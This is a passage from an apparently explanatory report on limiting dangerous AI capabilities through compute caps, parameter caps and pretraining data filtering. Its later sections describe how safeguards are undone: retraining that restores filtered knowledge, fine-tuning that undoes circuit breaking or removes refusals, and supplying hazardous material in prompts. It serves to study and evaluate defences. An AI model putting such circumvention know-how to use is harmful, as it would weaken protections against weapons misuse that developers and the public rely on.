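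Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. Transformers needed about eight times less compute than LSTMs to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that the switch to transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that they could reconstruct. At small scales, they found a total gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested.

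This is encouraging for supporters of a cap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 76 times for small models from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5 times a year. If methods improved that slowly at a fixed scale, the 10^24 FLOP cap would have to fall only to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP after four years. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

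However, the evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Ho objected that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude and that the study left out gains from post-training. A 10^24 cap would also permit runs nearly 80 times larger than the 2023 level in the study. Developers would therefore keep the gains that transformers already brought and lose only those that appear at larger scales.

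*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of the most favourable case for a cap:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. Further gains then require more compute, so a cap would eventually stop progress from both sources. But another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' findings, suggested in the same paper, is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because companies were building ever larger models. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work at the permitted scale.

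Discovering a new method can also take much less compute than exploiting it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no training compute. Half of the 36 would have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

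Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and secret work inside companies, so the actual amount of compute used was higher. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Among innovations that took significant compute, total compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if the trend continued. A cap at that level might then begin to slow research.

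The two studies are compatible. Researchers developed the transformer, for example, with very little compute, but its largest benefits came when companies trained much bigger models. A cap might similarly reduce the benefits of future discoveries without preventing the discoveries.

### Limiting research compute as a whole

A cap on single training runs would also let a company carry out thousands of experiments just below the limit. A 2026 proposal would therefore cap the total compute that an AI company uses for internal research and development. Below that cap, the company would pay a tax that rises with the amount used. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The cap is meant for dangers that might arrive suddenly, such as misalignment or catastrophic misuse, and the tax for gradual changes that give society time to adapt. Governments could adjust both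 as evidence came in.

The main purpose of limiting a company's total research compute is to slow algorithmic progress, especially if AI systems start to improve AI faster than people can respond. Barnett's data suggest that the limit would have to be strict. His example of a research budget is 10^21 FLOP a month, a thousandth of what MIRI's draft would allow in a single run. A limit on a company's total would also be harder to check than a limit on large runs, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use of AI, which can run on the same chips.

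### A different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects the assumption behind all these calculations that future AI will resemble today's. He expects the most dangerous systems to use a learning method that nobody has discovered yet, and his main evidence is the human brain. In his view, the cortex is a fairly uniform learning system whose basic design is simple enough to fit in the human genome. That same design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a similarly powerful learning method is possible in principle, and he thinks large language models lack it.

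Byrnes guesses that someone could train such a system from scratch, to human level and speed, on about one consumer gaming chip. If an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as that chip, the chip would need roughly one to three years at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold where monitoring begins under MIRI's draft. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could train these systems once the method was known. Knowing where every large data centre is would then help only a little.

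Byrnes argues that such a method could still be undiscovered, despite how much companies spend on AI. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years later than they could have, but gives wheels on suitcases as an example of one that did. He adds that even simple ideas can be hard to find. Researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework for it.

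Byrnes's estimate of one gaming chip is much weaker than the argument that a better method exists. The estimate depends on contested ideas about what the brain computes, and a method could be far more efficient than today's and still need a data centre. But a compute cap would fail even if his estimate were too low by a large factor. MIRI's drafters accept that their agreement would not hold if a new approach of this kind succeeded, which is one reason they want to restrict research.

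### What export controls suggest

No country has imposed a compute cap, but US export controls are a rough test of what happens when developers have less compute. The controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies have much less computing power than their American competitors. In 2025 Barnett predicted that this would do little to slow algorithmic progress in China, because Chinese researchers already had enough chips for the necessary experiments.

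*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap between open-weight and closed models was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

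Algorithmic progress could make up for part of the difference in compute. Ho's best guess is that it cuts the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer who matches an ability four to seven months later needs only a quarter to a half of the compute the first developer used. If the yearly reduction is threefold, the later developer needs more than half. If the Chinese developers' disadvantage in compute was larger than these savings, something else must also have helped them.

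The gap also depends on the test and the date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly larger estimate for the later GLM-5.3. A joint British and American evaluation tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 still completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. When the frontier advances quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

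Distillation is one of two complications that make it hard to treat these results as a test of a compute cap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Ho cautions that distillation does not account for all of China's catching up.

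The other complication is smuggling. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under the export controls. Barnett warns that governments may not know about smuggled chips because they leave no formal records. Any Chinese developers who obtained restricted chips worked under a looser limit than the official rules suggest.

Distillation and smuggling would both make compute look less important than it is, because distillation lets a company benefit from compute that another company used, and smuggling adds compute that nobody has counted. Export controls also leave American companies free to build better models, which Chinese companies can then copy, whereas a worldwide cap would restrict everyone. China's experience may therefore understate what a well-enforced worldwide cap could achieve. The gap between Chinese and American models may already be changing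 as the United States tightens its controls and acts against distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

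## Limiting the size of models

A parameter cap would limit how large a model can be, however long its developers train it, whereas a compute cap limits the amount of training. *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, an online forum post, suggests a maximum of a couple of hundred billion parameters. By comparison, one estimate puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 1.8 trillion. The proposer argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, since an AI with an IQ of 150 could do almost any human task except perhaps scientific research. He or she also argues that winning support for a cap would be hard, but much easier than solving AI safety.

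### What a parameter cap would restrict

A model stores what it learns in training in its parameters, so their number limits how much it can know. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested models on artificial facts and found that they store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used a different method and found 3.6. Size also limits how much computation a model can do on each token. Researchers can study a small model more easily because it has fewer parts and costs less to test.

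At those rates, a model with 200 billion parameters could hold 50 to 90 gigabytes of facts. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that seven billion parameters can store more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, and the proposed cap allows nearly thirty times as many parameters. A model of that size could store almost any particular body of dangerous knowledge that appeared in its training data.

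A parameter cap also doesn't limit how long developers can train a model. In the scaling law described earlier, a cap sets a minimum for the size term, but developers can keep shrinking the data term by training on more text. The 600-million-parameter model mentioned earlier, for example, was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter.

Anyone who has a model's files can count its parameters, but outsiders can only estimate the size of a closed model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) bases its estimates on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, because a model can't work out an obscure fact and must have stored it. The true size may be three times larger or smaller than the estimate, and a model trained to refuse many questions will look smaller than it is. Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active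 ones, so a cap meant to limit knowledge should count them all.

The forum post proposed enforcing the cap through standard AI software such as PyTorch. Commenters replied that much of this software is open source, so users could remove the limit or run a large model a few layers at a time. One suggested restricting the size of graphics chips instead. The proposer thought a limit on chip memory would be easier to enforce but would burden people training simple models and would not really cap model size. Another commenter expected political pressure to relax any cap, because a more accurate model might prevent road accidents or bad medical advice.

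### How small models gain ability

Developers who can't add parameters can improve a model in many other ways. They can train it for longer, as above, or train it on the outputs of another model, which is called distillation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI lists a score of 47% for Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with about 32 billion parameters. It lists 62% for a version that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its much larger R1.

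Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. It doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so it can't help a model meet a parameter cap, but it lets people run larger models on cheap hardware. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 16 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on a high-end gaming card. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026), a comparison of coding models, reports that quality falls substantially at one bit or with aggressive two-bit compression. This is roughly what one would expect if each parameter holds two to four bits of knowledge.

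Reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning and through the extra inference compute they use on each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate these two sources in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote to estimate what it would have scored if it had written only as much as the older model. Any improvement at equal length came from training, and the rest came from longer reasoning.

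| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The division is less clear-cut than the percentages suggest, because the training taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The figures also come from one early model. In a later paper, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord estimated that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given ability falls fast.

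If Ord was right about the starting point, the model gained between 24 and 49 points on these tests with no increase in size. A regulator who wanted to prevent such gains would have to limit inference compute as well. However, if longer reasoning takes 30 times as much computation for each answer, far fewer copies of the model can run on the same chips.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model's size. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five agent programs with models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. At each model size, the best program's average score was 0.56 to 0.82 higher than the worst program's. Larger models raised the scores of four of the programs by only 0.14 to 0.72. Web search can also make up for a small model's limited memory.

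Finally, a user can run many copies of a permitted model together, and each copy would comply with the cap. The copies can divide up a long task or try many solutions at once, though they all lack the same knowledge. Ord describes two large and very capable groups of agents from OpenAI, one with 1,200 members, but those cases don't show what a group of small models could do.

### How fast the required size has fallen

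In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) measured the combined effect of many of these improvements. Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each model's score was its average on six tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given score by then and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. A single unusual model affects this figure less than it would affect the size of the smallest model.

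The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar at other scores and on each test separately. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) had already described a steady rise in ability per parameter. Li puts the rate at a doubling every three and a half months, or about elevenfold a year.

Both rates depend on public tests, and developers can tune small models to score well on them, as Puri acknowledges. The leaderboard also closed in March 2025, when its best model averaged only 52%, so its data can't show how quickly small models are gaining more advanced abilities.

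More recent models have continued the trend. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in June 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Two years later, a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated size, scored 61%. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. In April 2026, *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* compared open models on building a phone app. Those with 10 to 15 billion active parameters did about as well as those with 32 to 40 billion, on hardware costing about a seventh as much. The comparison covered only one task, and the models' total parameter counts were larger than their active counts.

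Puri then asked what criminals could do with models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and estimated the computing power needed for four campaigns based on real cases.

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Disinformation | Automated accounts posting about Brexit | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
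| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images | About 100,000 images |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Telephone scams using a relative's voice | Live conversation with replies within seconds |

A single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, or Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates, which Puri had already multiplied by ten to allow for unknown tasks. Restricting hardware enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt ordinary work, since the computation used in one protein-structure experiment could produce hundreds of millions of fake messages or images.

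These results show that the campaigns are affordable. Puri assumed that models of this size were capable of carrying them out, and concedes that nobody has fully proved it. A study by Hackenburg and colleagues provides some support, finding that models with only seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. A cap of 200 billion parameters would do nothing to prevent such harms. None of the four campaigns involves biological weapons or automated AI research, so Puri's study provides little evidence about whether small models could cause the worst disasters.

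### Whether small models will catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that cheap models will eventually come close to the best. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading company whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The company pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in compute lowers its model's prediction error by less, while the cheap model keeps improving. Murray's article *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems* says the gap peaks after about five years, but the formula and growth rates stated in *Meek Models* give a little over three.

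The three researchers call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can study powerful models and design safeguards before everyone has such models. But their result is for a fixed budget, such as $1,000, which buys a larger model as compute gets cheaper. Under a parameter cap the model could not grow, so the size term in the scaling law would stop shrinking unless better methods made each parameter more effective. Their data on models of fixed size were inconclusive, but suggested that the gap was constant or widening.

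The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms is also doubtful. The later study of algorithmic progress by Gundlach and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, suggests that large developers gain far more. A small difference in average error may still decide a contest between opponents, such as an attacker and a defender.

### Whether a size limit would backfire

*Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger*, another forum post, argues that limits would produce more dangerous systems. It equates intelligence with abstraction, the ability to find general patterns, and describes abstraction as a form of compression. It argues that good abstractions are hard to build, so developers have little reason to seek them when they can simply enlarge a model, and that a hard limit would give them a reason. The resulting models might invent new rules, whereas present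 models only combine familiar ones, and might then improve very quickly. The post labels this last step speculation and calls the argument as a whole controversial and "not very well researched".

The post relies mainly on an analogy with the human brain. Apes seem smarter than elephants despite their smaller brains, and the width of a mother's hips limits the size of a baby's head. The post suggests that this limit pushed humans towards abstract thought.

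The analogy is weak. Human ancestors became more intelligent while their brains were growing, and a modern human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Many other animals also face limits on brain size but have not developed comparable abstract thought. The elephant is also a poor example of wasted capacity, because brain weight is a bad measure of the capacity that matters. An elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

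Experiments on language models give some support to the argument that limiting a model's size makes it generalise. *How much do language models memorize?* reports that models memorise their training text until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise. Smaller models reach that point with less data, but large models also reach it with enough data, so developers don't need a size limit to make models generalise.

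The claim about incentives is more plausible. A compute cap might have a similar effect (see the previous section), and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that some university laboratories already try to get more out of small training runs. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models smaller, and the tenfold yearly fall happened without any cap. Some tricks that help small models may be useless in large ones. If a cap did produce much more efficient methods that also worked at scale, the greatest danger would come when someone broke or repealed the cap and applied those methods to a large model.

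### Whether a temporary limit is worth having

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, dismissed caps on model size in 2023. He compared them to limits on the size of databases or the number of transistors in electronics, and wrote, "It's pointless and it won't age well." He thought regulation should address reckless uses of AI and monopolies, and leave the technology alone.

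The fall in required size supports his prediction that a fixed cap would become less effective over time. If the required size fell tenfold each year, an ability that first needed two trillion parameters would fit under a cap of 200 billion after one year. Regulators would have to lower the cap to two billion to keep that ability out for two more years.

Even a cap that fails after a year delays the ability by a year, which gives people time to prepare defences. Epoch AI's comparison suggests a delay of six to twelve months for models that fit on a gaming graphics card. The delay under a worldwide cap could be longer, because developers could not build larger models to distill into smaller ones. Chollet's objection is therefore strong against a cap meant to replace alignment permanently, but much weaker against one meant to delay dangerous capabilities.

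### What small models still do poorly

Small models are worst at remembering obscure facts, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify the work of a little-cited computer scientist. Li tested 100 open models with known release dates and found no clear improvement over time in factual knowledge at a given size. Scores rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which could be chance. They should have risen by 1.3 points a month if knowledge had become as compressible as reasoning. Better training can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened takes up about the same space however good the training is.

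*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) found a similar contrast using thousands of models released up to March 2026. It estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters could score about 94% on a hard mathematics test but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects and depends more on knowledge. The MMLU-Pro estimate probably understates what small models can do. Epoch AI lists scores of 74% and 77% on the same test for reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, compared with 87% for GPT-5. The gap between the 52% estimate and the small models' listed scores may come from how much reasoning each testing procedure allowed. Li's questions are better evidence of a lasting limit, because models can't work out the answers by reasoning.

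Small models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models of all sizes were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private tests, which developers can't easily prepare for. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in early 2026. Small open models are especially likely to be tuned to particular tests, so their real lag may be longer than the six to twelve months measured for models that run on a gaming card.

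A size limit is most promising where a threat depends on a lot of obscure knowledge, as some work on biological weapons might. Even there, a search tool could supply any published facts. Breaking into networks and automating AI research depend more on reasoning and on working through many steps, and small models have improved fastest at reasoning.

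## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering means removing material on a chosen subject before training. A model can't memorise a fact that never appears in its training data, so filtering targets knowledge more directly than a limit on model size does. A single developer can also do it cheaply, without waiting for a law or treaty. Several research groups have trained models with and without such material, so filtering has had more direct tests than compute or parameter caps. Most of these tests used small models and fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

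### How a filter works

Developers train language models on hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. Checking them all with a large language model would also take too much compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from more than 400 million documents with a two-stage filter that uses less compute.

The first stage searches documents for forbidden terms. To make the list, the researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on relevant subjects, then dropped those that were common across all of biology, which left 6,178. A simple text search flagged every document containing at least two of these terms, and about 91% of the collection passed.

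The second stage is a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It processes only the flagged documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted material. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest, because an existing model would already have learned from the removed text.

Any filter misses some dangerous material and removes some useful material, and reducing one error usually increases the other. In tests on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share was probably much lower in the real collection, where target documents are rarer than in the test set. The list included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

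O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They set the classifier's threshold at about 1%, so a document stayed only if the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless. This removed 5% of documents in the last stage of pretraining, which used a high proportion of scientific text. A threshold of 50% would have removed 2%.

The whole procedure added less than 1% to the compute needed for training. Preparing examples for the classifier with larger models took about two-thirds of that.

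### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where O'Brien works, carried out the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Training each model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

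The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they filtered the data using only the list of terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from the last stage. For a third, they added the classifier in the last stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same amount.

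They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be useful background for making a weapon. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

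| Test | No filter | List of terms only | List, with classifier in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version of the test, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of that may reflect skill at ruling out unlikely answers. General ability hardly changed, even though the filters removed a lot of harmless text.

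Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it could answer about half of the original questions, and they did not train any of the models to hold conversations or work as agents. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a weak model, but it is weaker evidence about models with expert knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The models' scores rose but stayed below those of the original unfiltered model. Earlier studies of similar safeguards had used at most 3,000 steps.

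For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. A little retraining undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Retraining on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. This is good evidence that filtering had removed knowledge that circuit breaking only suppressed.

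The resistance is still modest in absolute terms. Retraining took less than a day on two chips, and anyone who can do that could train for longer. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. EleutherAI's plain-language account, *Deep Ignorance*, calls the result "tamper-resistance" rather than robustness because enough good data would eventually overcome it.

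A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on their own, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the summaries, because filtering had removed the facts and not the ability to read and apply them. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection across the tests than either method alone. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

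The developer of a closed model controls both its retraining and its access to documents. EleutherAI even sees an advantage in models' ability to use supplied information, because a company could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology while keeping it from everyone else. Nobody can enforce such an arrangement on an open-weight model.

Besides filtering the data, the team trained models on documents containing false biology, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not work, and in many tests the false documents raised the models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

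### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published a similar study in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which they had removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. By the same measure, the reduction in *Deep Ignorance* was 42% to 50% on multiple-choice questions, and more when the models rated each answer separately. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, writing, programming or mathematics. They did not test whether retraining could restore the lost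 knowledge.

They also compared six kinds of classifier and found that success on labelled examples did not guarantee a good filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, was the most accurate when given written rules about what to remove, but scanning all the training data with it would have cost too much, so they used it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting filter slightly increased the new model's score on weapons questions, and the smaller classifier worked better by itself. Chen and colleagues suspect that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too different from real documents.

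OpenAI got a less favourable result with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it was about to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections, but it had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in this way. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing requests so that refusals would not hide their capabilities.

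The two did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also suggested a more encouraging interpretation, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

The OpenAI result probably differs from that of *Deep Ignorance* largely because of how much relevant material was left in the training data. A model learns more from the first documents on a subject than from later ones, so removing half of the documents may do little. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything relevant. They also compared models that differed only in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini were separate products. The OpenAI result is therefore good evidence against relying on partial filtering but weak evidence against thorough filtering.

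### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document may contain a few sentences of the knowledge that developers want to leave out. An article about farming, for example, might briefly explain how to treat an infection. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or remove the entire article. Even a few sentences can matter because models can learn from fragments. In 2019 GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents, although its developers had tried to train it on English alone.

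Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that acts on individual tokens. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology and other subjects. Neither version of the filter trained the model to predict medical tokens. The first left those tokens in the model's input, and the second, which worked better, replaced each one with a blank placeholder.

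They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them with unfiltered models. On medical text, the largest model trained with placeholders did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent compute about thirtyfold. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its knowledge fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

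Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Filtered models still improved at medicine, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. This is encouraging, but the largest model was tiny by current standards, and a much larger one might work out the missing medical knowledge from other subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data.

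A developer may also want a model to recognise and refuse questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical ones. The model trained on filtered documents often refused non-medical questions too. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

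### Training knowledge into a removable part

Every filter depends on labels that mark which material is dangerous, and some labels will be wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that doesn't require a developer to find all the dangerous material. The model trains on everything, but the dangerous knowledge goes mainly into a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes.

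Before training, the researchers reserve a few components in every layer for the unwanted subject. They then divide the training data into three groups:

- **Text labelled as dangerous** changes only the reserved components.
- **Text labelled as safe** trains the model with the reserved components switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Text with no clear label** trains the whole network in the usual way.

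After training, the researchers set the reserved components to zero.

This method can cope with mislabelled data because the reserved components specialise early. Once they have begun to handle biology, for example, they also respond most strongly to unlabelled biology data. Training then adjusts them more than the rest of the network, which specialises them further. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the adjustments.

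They tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one experiment they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved components, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled Spanish. The share was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

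Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At a given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered articles. The method required about 5% to 6% more compute. The models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured only how well they predicted text. The researchers expect that a model trained this way could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as filtered models can.

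*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each model has several removable modules, so one training run can produce versions with different abilities for different users. The method did about as well as filtering when labels were complete, and removed the unwanted abilities much more effectively when they were incomplete.

A developer that keeps the complete version for trusted users still has a dangerous model to protect. If someone stole that version, deleting the modules from the public one would have achieved little. With ordinary filtering, the developer never creates the dangerous version.

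### How much retraining undoes the effect

Estimates of how well filtered models resist retraining differ enormously. The lowest comes from *DETER* (2026), a November study that filtered medical text.

| Study | Parameters | Subject removed | Retraining needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Background to biological threats | More than 300 million tokens |
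| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens |

Part of the difference probably arises because *Deep Ignorance* counted correct answers, while the other two studies measured how well a model predicted text on the subject. A model may get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it learns many facts. The filters also differed in how much relevant text they missed. Even so, a result of 0.1 million tokens shows that developers can't assume every filtered model will resist retraining as well as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

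*DETER* also tests a way to strengthen filtering by training the model against medical text during pretraining. This raised the required retraining to 2.1 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading method of unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. As models grew, the retraining needed fell as a share of the original training compute, and it fell faster for unlearning than for filtering. Filtering may therefore remain harder to undo than other safeguards, even as undoing it takes a smaller share of the compute used to train the model.

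### Why broad subjects are easier to filter than narrow behaviours

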